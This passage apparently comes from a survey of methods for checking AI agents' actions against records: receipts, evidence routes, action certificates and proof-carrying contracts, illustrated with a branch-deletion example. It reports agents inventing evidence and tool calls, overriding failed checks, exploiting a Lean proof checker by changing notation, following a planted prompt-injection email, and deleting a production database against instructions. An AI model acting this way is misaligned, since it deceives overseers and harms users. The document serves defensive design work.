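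Graydon and Lehman's point about the right number of defeaters looks even stronger after Rohlinger and colleagues' analysis, since two reviewers with expert help could not agree on which defeaters were good. Graydon and Lehman's questions about supervision also remain open. None of these experiments measured whether people made better decisions with a model's help, or compared a model with a simple checklist. The argument about cost applies less well to agents, because no engineer currently writes a safety argument for each tool call, and the alternatives to a model's argument are a permission rule or no argument.

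According to Yu and colleagues, Diemert and others responded to the criticism in 2025 with a method for weighing the risks and benefits of each proposed use, and called for common standards for evaluating results.

### Checklists for agents

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* groups the defeaters from six published safety arguments into seven categories, partly so that they can be used as a checklist. An agent could use such a checklist as easily as an engineer could. The questions in the table are invented examples of what each category might prompt an agent to ask about the 14 branches.

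| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Does "old" mean the same thing in the request and in the evidence? |
| Operating context | Is this the repository that the user was working in? |
| Validity of evidence | When did the server last update its activity record? |
| Requirements | Is the request ambiguous about which branches to delete? |
| Structure of the system | Is there a backup if the deletion turns out to be wrong? |
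| Adversaries | Could someone other than the user have written the request? |
| Uncertainty | What could the agent not find out? |

The question about requirements leads directly to D1. That is encouraging, but writing a good question is easy when you already know the doubt it should produce. The taxonomy's developers suggest it could help language models find a wider range of defeaters, but they have not tested this and leave studies with human users to later work. They also warn that people who follow fixed categories may stop looking for anything outside them.

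A category only tells the agent where to look, but Defeater Cards, a record format that Gohar and colleagues propose, could make it describe what it finds in detail. The format has sections for what, why, who, when, where and how, with fields for the claim affected, the reasoning and assumptions behind the doubt, its severity, the conditions that trigger it, and any risk that remains after someone addresses it. While developing the format, the team noticed that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Requiring a trigger and a consequence makes it harder to write such vague defeaters.

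In one of the team's examples, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The original argument assumed that extra sensors would make detection more reliable. Filling in the card showed that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The card also records that the proposed fix is not available on every drone, which a one-line defeater would probably have left out.

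A program could refuse any card with an empty field, but an author could still leave out or mislabel serious doubts, a practice that Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". Reviewing a long card for every tool call would also be tedious. An agent could perhaps fill in four fields (the claim, the reason, the consequence and the status) for most doubts and complete the full card only if the action is irreversible.

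### Measuring the doubts that nobody raised

No list of the defeaters that apply to an argument is known to be complete, so nobody can measure what share of them a model misses. The taxonomy reflects this by including "unknown unknowns" under uncertainty. Gohar and Lutz reported that GPT-3.5 missed fewer than 15% of the known defeaters, but the model also suggested five new ones for the drone, so the list was incomplete. The true share it missed could be much higher.

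Statisticians have a partial solution, which ecologists use to estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest. Suppose two models search the same argument independently. One finds 10 sensible doubts, the other finds 12, and six are on both lists. The second model found six of the first model's 10, so it seems to find about 60% of what there is. If its 12 doubts are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

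10 × 12 / 6 = 20

The two models together have found 16, so about four are missing. This estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent and every doubt is equally easy to find. Language models learn from much the same text and may all tend to overlook doubts about unstated assumptions, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. For example, if both models returned the same 10 doubts, the formula would estimate that none were missing, even if neither had found D1.

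Testing with planted problems would be more reliable. A developer could create several hundred simulated tasks in which the obvious action causes harm for one known reason, such as an ambiguous request or a branch that a release process still needs, and measure how often the agent names that reason before acting. The test would not cover kinds of problem the developer had not thought of, but it would allow a fair comparison between models, or between the same model with and without a checklist. Some of the tasks should contain no problem, since an agent that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

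## Tying claims to records the agent did not write

An agent can raise the right doubt and still answer it with evidence that does not exist. Suppose the agent in the branch example raises D1, the doubt about local branches, and writes beneath it that the user replied, "Yes, delete all 14 from the shared server." The argument is valid under the Assurance 2.0 rules even if the user never sent that message, because some evidence is present. It would also be valid if the merge list were genuine but a week old, or came from another repository. A checker can catch most of these errors, but only if it looks up the evidence in records that the agent cannot write or alter.

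### Five tests for a record

A record has to pass five tests before it can support a claim.

| Test | Example from the branch deletion | Can a program run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The record exists | Did the user send the reply that the agent quotes? | Yes, by looking it up |
| It is authentic | Has anyone altered the merge list since the server produced it? | Yes, by checking a signature |
| It is current | Has anyone added work to the branches since then? | Yes, if the server reports later changes |
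| It concerns this object | Does the list cover this repository and all 14 branches in the command? | Yes, by comparing names |
| It bears on this claim | Does "clean up old branches" show that the user wanted these remote branches deleted? | Only by applying a rule that people have written |

Good's measure of evidential strength is one way to think about whether a record bears on a claim, but a program cannot supply the probabilities the measure requires. A program can run the other tests with a lookup or a comparison if the record has the right fields. If a merge list omits the repository's name, for example, a program cannot use it to check that the list is for the right repository.

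Auditors distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. Completeness matters for claims about absence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies this distinction to agents and points out that a signed log can still be missing entries. In the branch example, the evidence that nobody else is using the branches is that the activity record has no entries for 90 days. This shows there was no activity only if the server would have recorded any.

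Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's log with a record that someone else writes and in which every relevant action must appear. In a teaching example with invented records, a firm claims that its agent had prior approval for every email with an attachment that it sent outside the firm in March. The auditor has the agent's log, the mail gateway's list of deliveries, and an authorisation server's list of approved permissions. For one email, all three agree. For another, the gateway shows a delivery, but the server's list, which is complete for that period, has no permission for it, so this email contradicts the claim. The part of the server's list covering the hour when the agent sent a third email was lost in a storage migration. The verdict for that email is "undecidable", much like "unsupported" in Assurance 2.0, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

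Records are most likely to go missing when a system is under strain. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), several published designs write their audit records in the background or let actions continue when logging fails. In current drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, the approver instead gives no answer until the record is in durable storage. A logging fault then stops the agent, which seems reasonable for irreversible deletions but not for reading files.

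### Receipts from the system that runs the tools

An agent requests a tool call, but separate software carries it out, so that software can write a receipt, a record of the call that the agent had no part in making. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a framework that writes a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the name of the tool, the number of results, selected facts such as the senders of emails, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to.

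The model then labels each factual statement in its answer with the receipt it relies on, and marks whether the statement repeats the tool's output or is inferred from it. A program compares the statements with the receipts and flags mismatches, such as when the model reports five emails but the receipt shows three.

Basu tested this on 1,200 simulated answers containing a planted falsehood and 600 without one. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and 82.3% of inferences that the model presented as facts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the six types of falsehood were equally common and their rates average 87%. Looking up the receipts should catch every invented tool call, so NabaOS presumably missed 6% of them because it misread the model's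 prose.

A per-action argument can avoid some of that difficulty. The agent could cite only a receipt number for each claim, and the checker could fetch the receipt's contents itself, so the agent could not misreport them.

Other designs differ in when they compare the agent's account with the record. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) compares them before a reply reaches the user, and any statement that the agent changed something must match a receipt from the same turn. Its receipts also distinguish a call that the system rejected before running it from one that ran and failed, which matters if a deletion stopped halfway. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent keeps its own account of an investigation while three independent programs record its tool messages, shell commands and file changes. Another program later compares the account with these records and scores the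 agent's accuracy. The score can help in deciding how far to trust the agent next time, but it comes too late to stop an action.

### Fixing the requirements before looking

Receipts show what happened, but an agent with genuine receipts can still draw too strong a conclusion from them. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses this for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In its running example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if the report has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory. Each sufficient combination of checks is an "evidence route".

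PRIME works in five steps:

1. People or a model write the routes for every possible conclusion, using only the organisation's requirements. A separate program, the runtime, checks that the routes are well formed and stores their hash. Only then can anyone run checks, so a failed check cannot lead the agent to relax the requirements.
2. The agent chooses checks, and the runtime records each result in a ledger as true or false. Everything else stays unknown.
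3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime refuses unless the ledger completes a route to that conclusion or to a stronger one. Fixed templates produce the wording of the report, so the agent cannot overstate the result in its own prose.
4. The runtime tells the agent which is the strongest conclusion it could still reach with its remaining tool calls, and which checks that would take. If the curator's review is missing, for example, it suggests checking the link.
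5. If the agent stops early, the runtime can run the remaining checks itself. Khosravi and Huo call this completion.

A content rule like those of Murugesan and colleagues could already require a message that mentions remote branches. In PRIME, either that message or a confirmation that lists the branches by name could support the claim that the user asked for the deletion. An agent with only the instruction "clean up old branches" would have neither, so the runtime would direct it to ask the user.

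### The experiment on 480 tasks

Khosravi and Huo built 480 tasks from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task has three possible conclusions of increasing strength, and code determines which ones the records justify. The main model, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, could make up to 20 tool requests per task. An agent scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 for the strongest justified conclusion it reports, and zero otherwise. Some tasks support only a weak conclusion or none, so the highest possible average is 59.2.

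| Agent | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Tasks with a conclusion, where one was possible | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0% | 59.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent with the routes and ledger, but no enforcement | 26.7% | 99.0% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusal only | 0.0% | 99.0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME with directions | 0.0% | 100.0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with directions and completion | 0.0% | 100.0% | 59.2 |

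Giving the agent more information made unjustified conclusions more common, partly because the agent then reported conclusions much more often. In 67 tasks it also overrode its own results, reporting a conclusion even though every route to it had a failed check in the ledger.

The zeros were certain before the experiment began, because PRIME's routes were the same requirements that the benchmark used for scoring, and its checks read the records exactly. The experiment is more informative about how refusal affects the agent's score. With refusal alone, the agent tended to settle for a weak conclusion and scored lower than the agent without enforcement. Adding directions and completion raised its score above that of the agent without enforcement.

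The 26.7% figure is probably a poor guide to current models. Without enforcement, two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reported unjustified conclusions on 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. The small Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 0.4%, because it hardly ever reported anything. But the guarantee against unjustified reports does not depend on the model, so it would also apply to a newer one.

Enforcement also does not require PRIME. Khosravi and Huo rebuilt several rival systems on the same tools, and three of them also had no unjustified conclusions, with scores between 38.7 and 52.0. They concede that an ordinary script is a workable alternative when the checks are exact and everyone knows where the evidence is. Checking the merge status of a branch meets these conditions fairly well.

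The user's message is harder because somebody has to interpret it. On 240 tasks, Khosravi and Huo replaced some of the exact checks with a model's judgement of a text. PRIME then reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for the agent without enforcement. The runtime had recorded wrong judgements and then applied the rules to them. When it required two matching judgements, the rate fell to 0.8%, but this took 1.2 extra model calls per task and slightly lowered the score. In the branch deletion, the claim that rests on a text is the most likely to be wrong, so refusal alone would help least there.

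### What PRIME's guarantees assume

Khosravi and Huo prove that, whatever the agent does, PRIME never shows a user a conclusion that the routes and ledger do not justify. This assumes that only the runtime can change the ledger, that it records results faithfully, and that the templates never overstate a conclusion. An agent that could edit the ledger would defeat the system. Under these assumptions, the only remaining sources of error are the rules and the recorded results:

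P(user sees a wrong conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a recorded result is wrong)

They also prove that PRIME will find the strongest conclusion the records justify, but this completeness result needs many more assumptions. The conclusions must form a single order from weak to strong, and the rules must be correct. Every check must return the right answer from a known place, with no evidence withheld and no logical dependencies between the checks. Completion must be on, and enough tool calls must remain to settle every condition on the relevant routes.

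The last requirement is stricter than it sounds. In one example, the most ambitious route takes three checks, and PRIME uses all three before learning that the route is blocked. A weaker conclusion takes only two checks by its own route, but PRIME needs five in total to be sure of reaching it.

### Evidence that goes out of date

The records in PRIME's tasks do not change while the agent works. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) test agents in a simulated factory where production continues during a repair. The agent must find a hidden fault using old maintenance records and its own inspections.

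Before the agent starts, a language model reads the old records and proposes general rules, such as a pattern of symptoms that points to a certain fault. A program admits a rule only if it uses known types of object and relation, cites at least one real record, and passes further tests for rules of its kind. During the repair, the model proposes diagnoses and actions, and the program compares their conditions with the latest readings. A condition is true if the readings satisfy it, false if they contradict it, and unknown if there is no reading. The program refutes a diagnosis if any of its conditions is false and confirms it only if all of them are true. An action that needs a diagnosis as justification can run only while that diagnosis is confirmed and the action's own conditions still hold.

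On 36 tasks in a medium-sized factory, OntoAct repaired 83.3% of faults, compared with 66.7% for the best of six alternatives. It averaged 2.4 failed repairs per task, compared with 11.9 for that alternative. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it repaired every fault and averaged 0.44 failed repairs per task. These results compare whole systems, so they do not show how much the checks on conditions contributed. NeSyC, another system that checks actions against learned rules, made no repairs, successful or failed. In a separate survival game, Lee and colleagues found that NeSyC had learned conditions so restrictive that it kept waiting instead of acting.

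OntoAct blocks an action if a condition is false, but not just because a reading is missing. This is sensible in a factory simulation, where an agent has to experiment and a failed repair only wastes time. A checker for deletions should be stricter, because under OntoAct's rule an agent could delete a branch that nobody had checked for unmerged work.

Evidence can also change after the approver has accepted it. Haryanto's position paper *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes linking every action to its evidence, so that a change in the evidence withdraws approval until somebody reassesses the action. The links would also separate facts observed in a system of record from summaries and predictions, because a model's summary can become outdated without any sign of it. Nobody has implemented the design, and Haryanto leaves open how to prevent a change between the check and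 the action. Git already partly solves this problem for branches, because the delete command can name the exact version of each branch that the agent checked, and the server will refuse if a colleague has added work since.

### A certificate for each action

The closest published design to a per-action argument may be *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, in which Wang (2026) proposes a certificate for each important action. A company may run agents in several products that record actions differently, and the certificate is meant to look the same in all of them. It has five parts:

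- an envelope that describes the action, its purpose, who requested it, who owns the relevant policy, and which systems the agent may use
- receipts from the software that ran the agent, covering up to four stages from before the input to before the output
- receipts for any human approval, with the person, the decision and the time
- the stored material that someone would need to replay the decision
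- hashes and other references for detecting later changes

The envelope also records the boundary that the action crosses, which Wang calls externality. This includes whether the destination is public, whether the agent used a company account or a personal one, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The same upload command could be harmless on an internal server but serious on a public website.

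The system builds the certificate at five checkpoints. It first decides whether to allow the action, block it, simulate it or ask for approval. It then opens a record of the action, stores the assumptions behind it, waits for approval if necessary, and finally adds the outcome. Blocked actions also get a certificate. The stored assumptions are the nearest equivalent to the claims in a safety case, but the system does not require evidence for each one and has no place for defeaters.

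Wang also classifies approvals by how much control they gave, since a box marked "approved" could mean several things:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The system could stop the action before it had any effect. |
| Delegated runtime control | Another system enforced the decision, and the certificate preserves a record of it. |
| Runtime controlled | The action ran without a firm stop for review. |
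| Observe only | The evidence arrived after the action ran or the agent abandoned it. |

A per-action argument can serve as a condition for acting only if something in the system can stop the action. If the approval is "observe only", the argument can improve the log but can't block the action.

### What removing each part did

Wang tested the design on 24 scenarios, each replayed in four kinds of agent software to make 96 traces. The correct decision was to allow the action in 24 traces, simulate it first in 20, require approval in 28 and block it in 24. The full system chose correctly in all 96 traces, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a single risk score. Wang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

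| Version | Correct decisions | Sent for human review | Hash unchanged on replay | Closed with a full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 29.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Without externality | 87.5% | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Without approval classes | 91.7% | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Without integrity checks | 100% | 29.2% | 0% | 70.8% |

Without externality, the system made 12 wrong decisions and sent fewer actions to a person, because it could no longer detect risks that came from the destination. Removing the approval classes caused 8 wrong decisions and more reviews. Removing the integrity checks did not change any decisions, as expected, since they only protect the record.

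The perfect score is weak evidence. Wang developed the system and has not released the scenarios, the policy thresholds or the routing rules, so nobody else can tell whether the correct answers are sensible or whether the rules were fitted to them. The 96 traces are also not independent tests, because they come from 24 scenarios repeated four times. The most useful figure may be that the certificates had, on average, only 51.6% of the receipts they should have had, because some of the agent software reported little or nothing.

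### What "proof" means in these systems

Wang's title adapts "proof-carrying code", a method in which a program comes with a logical proof that a computer can check. The "proof" in Wang's certificate is instead a bundle of stored inputs, decisions and receipts that someone can use to replay the decision. The replay recalculates the risk assessment and compares the policy and the record with the stored versions. If everything matches, this shows that the same inputs still lead to the same decision, but not that the policy is good.

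Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, use the word in a similar sense but make stricter demands on the system. Their record of a run has three parts: a contract stating what the agent may do and for how long, a signed sequence of events, and the settings and inputs needed for a replay. A program accepts the record only if it is well formed and passes five checks:

1. The run began with permission under a contract that was in force.
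2. Every action with an effect has a signed decision that allows it.
3. No action had an effect after a refusal.
4. Each event includes the hash of the one before it, so an alteration breaks the chain.
5. The stored settings and inputs match the hashes in the events.

Rhodes and Kang prove a theorem about the record. If a record passes even though the run broke one of the system's guarantees, then somebody must have forged a signature or found two inputs with the same hash, or the installation must have failed in one of three ways: an effect went unrecorded, the run used an undeclared input, or the recorder's clock went backwards.

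To prevent unrecorded effects, they also say that only one component should hold the credentials for making changes, and that it should have to obtain a sealed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. In the case of the branches, the agent would have no password for the shared server, and the component that did could not delete anything without leaving a record. This also makes it much easier to keep the complete records that Zhao and colleagues call for. Wang's design accepts software that cannot offer this and discloses the gap. That is more practical for a company with many products, but it leaves the approver with less to rely on.

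Rhodes and Kang tested the checking program with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. It rejected every record in which they had altered the events or bypassed the approval step, and it accepted every unaltered record. They say this follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run on a single machine, so speed is not a serious objection.

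### Whether logs are enough to reconstruct a decision

Most agents run with much poorer records. *Faramesh* (2026) explains that ordinary execution logs record effects, such as a file change or a network request, but not why the system permitted them. In July 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to make changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, observes that the deletion is easy to establish afterwards, but the authority, policy and reasoning behind it may not be.

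Solozobov examined sample records from six widely used kinds of agent software, including those from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, for seven kinds of information about a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and most of the samples lacked the agent's reasoning. Each product had only one sample, taken from worked examples rather than real use, and one person classified them all. The results are too limited to rank the products, but they are a reason to check a product's records before relying on them.

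In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scores records on 12 items, such as the exact model version, the tool permissions and the errors. An item counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the score is the average. Two public records and one real test log scored between 0.458 and 0.667, and an artificial record built as a good example scored 0.833. None of the four met the conditions for replaying the decision with something changed, such as a different permission. Both public records scored 0.458 but had different gaps, so an approver could not tell from the score alone what was missing.

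Sources disagree somewhat about what a record must contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including plans it rejected. *Faramesh* considers a decision record complete if someone can use it to repeat the authorisation and detect tampering, without seeing the agent's reasoning. This narrower standard is easier to meet and does not depend on the agent's honesty, but it covers only why the system allowed the action. To learn why the agent thought the branches were old, an investigator would need the agent's own account. A per-action argument would at least preserve that account in a form that others can check.

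### When every record is true

Suppose the user has confirmed the deletion, naming all 14 remote branches, and genuine, current records show that each one is merged and idle. But an automated process still builds an old version of the product from one of them, and the deletion breaks that process. Every claim beneath the top one is true, or at least has a record that passes all five tests, but a request, a merge and 90 idle days are not enough reason to delete a branch.

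Authentic records cannot determine what counts as enough evidence. In PRIME, the people or model that write the routes decide this. In Proof of Execution, the contract does, and Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract permits a harmful action, the record of that action will still be valid. Basu's receipts do not test whether the agent's reasoning is right. Even a genuine approval may not cover the action the agent then takes.

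Khosravi and Huo measured how often rules go wrong when a model writes them. They had Qwen2.5-32B turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into evidence routes, which they applied to 1,999 registered trials. Compared with an independent tracker of the same registry, 70 of the conclusions were too strong. In 55 of those cases, the trial's sponsor had filed a type of certificate that can extend the deadline, and the model had left that extension out of the rules. The records were accurate, and the program followed its instructions. A company writing rules for deleting branches has no regulation to start from and no independent tracker to compare with, so it would probably discover such omissions only from deletions that went wrong.

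## Actions that carry a formal proof

PRIME and Proof of Execution both apply rules written in advance, and a rule can permit a harmful action if its author overlooked a situation. Another approach is to specify only the conditions that must stay true, such as a spending limit, and require the agent to prove that each tool call cannot violate them. The proof must be formal, meaning that a program can check that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Computer scientists developed this method in the 1990s to run other people's programs safely.

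### Proof-carrying code

An operating system sometimes has to run a stranger's program inside its own memory, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such a program should arrive with a formal proof that it obeys a published safety policy. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

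1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which includes a condition for each operation. For example, a program may read from a memory address only if the address is a valid one.
2. The program's author works out a logical statement from the program and the policy. If this statement, the "verification condition", is true, the program obeys the policy. The author proves it and sends the proof along with the program.
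3. The recipient works out the verification condition again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the recipient can run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks.

The recipient does not need to trust the author. Altering the program in transit also changes the verification condition, so the old proof will usually no longer be valid. If it is still valid, the altered program is safe too.

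Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic for an application. His hand-written filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones in a standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses at run time.

Finding the proofs was harder than checking them. The core of a simple checker took only a couple of pages of code, but Necula doubted that his way of producing proofs would work for programs of realistic size. He hoped that compilers would eventually generate the proofs.

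In arithmetic, too, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A formal proof records the result of the search, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Even for kinds of statement where no program can decide every case, a program can check a proof of a particular one.

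In 1999, Appel and Felten applied the idea to requests for access and called it proof-carrying authentication. Suppose a policy lets project members read a file, and the personnel office has signed a statement that Alice is a member. Alice's request would include a proof that combines the two, and the server would only have to check it. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, describes a working system of this kind, built partly to help organisations with different rules work together. But a proof that a policy allows a request does not show that granting it is harmless. An agent with permission to delete any branch on the server could prove that it was allowed to delete all 14.

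### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires proofs about what a tool call will do. The people involved agree on a contract in a formal language. The agent then works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passwords, money and documents that the contract protects. The Airlock makes a tool call only if it comes with a correct proof that the call keeps to the contract.

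A contract has six parts:

- the state, which consists of the records that matter to the agreement, such as money committed and bookings made
- the clauses, which are conditions on the state that must hold at every moment
- the view, which is the part of the state the agent may see
- the tools the agent may use, each with a model of what it can do
- a control routine that only the Airlock can run, which starts the contract and keeps it within its clauses between calls
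- a test for whether the contract is active

A tool's model must cover every state that might occur during a call, including partway through, though it may also include states that never occur. The model of a booking tool would have to cover a confirmation, a refusal, a timeout, and relevant changes that other people make during the call.

From the clauses, the model and the agent's view, the Airlock forms the proof obligation, which is the exact statement that the agent must prove before the call may run. Write C(s) for "state s satisfies the clauses" and D(i, s, s′) for "a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′". The obligation is then:

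For every active state s that satisfies C(s) and matches the agent's view,
(a) D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
(b) C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′).

Condition (b) is the safety requirement. Without condition (a), a call that the model does not cover would satisfy (b) automatically.

The agent has to prove that the call keeps to the contract in every state it cannot rule out, so the less it knows, the more states the proof must cover. If it can't see whether a colleague has just added work to a branch, it must prove that deleting the branch keeps to the contract either way. It might be able to prove this if the delete tool refuses whenever a branch has changed, as Git can.

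The Airlock has to form the obligation itself because an agent that chose the statement could prove something irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a system for submitting proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents changed the notation so that the statement on the page no longer meant what it appeared to mean. The Airlock can avoid this by building the obligation directly in the internal form that Lean's checker uses, where the agent's notation has no effect.

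The agent can write the proof itself or leave it to a separate program. Conditions may change before the call is made, so the proof has to show that the call will still be safe after a stated number of control steps. If the Airlock accepts the proof in time, it makes the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

The control routine matters most when doing nothing is risky. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs with a spending limit of €100. The bill so far is €80, the jobs cost €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The contract must reserve €10 for the shutdown, which leaves €10 to spend. The control routine can therefore wait another five minutes, but then it must stop the jobs, whatever the agent is doing.

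### Booking a trip for €2,000

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. The contract has three clauses:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.

The Airlock holds a separate €300 payment for the agency. If the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, the agency gets the money without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets it back.

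The table follows part of a session, with the obligations in simplified form.

| Request | What the agent must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for €260 | The hotel has a rating of at least 7, and 0 + 260 ≤ 2,000. | Refused, because it has no rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Asking for a rating breaks no clause. | Accepted; the rating is 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Asking for a rating breaks no clause. | Accepted; the recorded 5 comes back |
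| Rate Hotel Aurora | Asking for a rating breaks no clause. | Accepted; the rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for €900 | 8 ≥ 7, and 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. | Accepted; €900 committed |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The address belongs to the consulate. | Refused |
| Collect the €300 | All three nights are booked and the visa is granted. | Refused, because the visa is pending |

The agent requested the Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The email was a prompt injection, which is text that somebody planted to redirect the agent. The Airlock did not detect the commission or the attack, and did not need to, because each request required a proof of a false statement.

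The payment tool records the maximum amount of each payment against the €2,000 limit before it asks the provider to issue the payment, so a payment that times out still counts. After the Aurora booking, the agent could book two more nights at €500 each, for a total of €1,900. If it booked the second night at €500 and then tried to book a €700 room for the third, the total would be €2,100 and no proof would exist.

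Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed rule that caps each night at €600. The rule keeps the total below €2,000, but it blocks the Aurora even though €900 + €500 + €500 is within budget. They prove that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, no safe rule permits a call whose obligation is false, so the obligation is the most permissive safe rule.

For this contract, however, an ordinary program could reach the same decisions by adding up the reservations and comparing the ratings. Proofs are more useful when a clause is easy to state but its consequences are hard to work out. For a self-driving car, the clause might be "no crash", but nobody can easily list every situation in which braking or steering would lead to one. With proofs, the agent only has to show that its action satisfies the clause in the situation it is in.

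### What the theorems promise

The paper's main theorems cover the whole run of a contract, including moments when a call is half finished, and depend on seven assumptions. The possible failures in the table are invented.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail on the family's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Whatever the checker accepts is true. | A bug lets through a false proof about the Belvedere's rating. |
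| Coverage | Each model includes every state that can occur during a call. | The booking model leaves out a fee that the tool adds to the committed total. |
| Start and control | The contract becomes active only with its clauses satisfied, and the control routine keeps them satisfied. | The routine waits too long and misses the deadline. |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm, reads the state after each operation, and runs exactly the call that the proof covers. | Other software changes the price after the check. |
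| Fidelity | The records remain a correct description of the world. | The provider charges more than the ledger allows for. |
| Adequacy | If the records are correct and satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wanted. The same applies to the goal. | The family also wanted free cancellation, but no clause requires it. |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock. | The agent knows the password to the payment account. |

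If the first four assumptions are true, the clauses hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. If fidelity and adequacy are also true, the intended protection holds in the world as well as in the records. With isolation, both results apply to every agent, including a malicious one, without a new analysis of the tools for each agent.

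Another theorem covers how a contract ends. The contract may never start because the initial conditions fail. If it starts, it can close by settlement, which requires the goal to hold, or by termination, which requires one of the agreed stopping conditions to hold. This assumes that only the settlement and control routines can change the contract's status, and that control terminates the contract exactly when it finds that a stopping condition holds. If there is a deadline and the recorded time is correct, settlement or termination begins by the deadline.

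None of this guarantees a holiday. An agent that never finds a proof will never overspend, but it will not book anything either.

The researchers have checked their theorems in Lean, but they haven't tested whether agents can find the proofs in time or finish useful work. They say such a test should measure completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system that rejects everything cannot score well.

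### When a tool's model is wrong

A proof about a payment is only as reliable as its assumptions about how the provider behaves. Suppose the contract assumes that charges never exceed the amount reserved, but the provider lets merchants go 10% over. The family's three nights, with €1,900 reserved, could then cost €2,090, even though every proof was correct and the ledger still showed €1,900.

The remedy is to reserve the amount plus the tolerance, which works only if somebody already knows about the tolerance. The Aurora would then count as €990 and the other nights as €550 each, so the Airlock would reject the third booking.

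A broader model is safer but can leave the agent unable to act. If other people could charge any amount to the same account at any time, an accurate model would have to allow for overspending during every call, and no call could be proved safe. The designers therefore have to limit what can happen as well as describe it, for example by letting only the Airlock issue payments from the account.

Records can also prove less than they seem to. An authentic booking confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but the hotel might still cancel. The contract has to specify whether a "booked" entry means that a confirmation arrived or that the hotel is holding the room. In the second case, the proof depends on the hotel honoring the booking.

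To make this work reusable, Ciliberto and colleagues propose modules that package a tool with its model and the conditions it depends on. They prove that the guarantees of a payment module and a booking module still hold in a contract that uses both, provided that neither causes changes that the other's analysis excludes. If the payment provider changed its rules, users could trace which contracts needed rechecking. The conditions packaged in each module deserve most of the scrutiny. The paper cites a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, which found that formally verified systems had failed because of their specifications and their connections to unverified software.

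### Who writes the specification

The people who sign the contract decide what it protects, and they can easily leave something out. In one of the paper's examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates or destinations, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that "formalizer agents" could draft clauses from a description in ordinary language, explain them, and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but nobody would want. Showing the family a Rome flight with a Paris hotel would probably work better than asking them to read logic. Nobody has tested this, though, and a formalizer could overlook the same things as the people it was helping. Templates that others have already reviewed would reduce the number of new clauses to write.

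The same problem arises with the branches. If a contract required only that each remote branch be merged before deletion, the agent could prove that all 14 met this requirement and delete them.

The paper lists several other risks:

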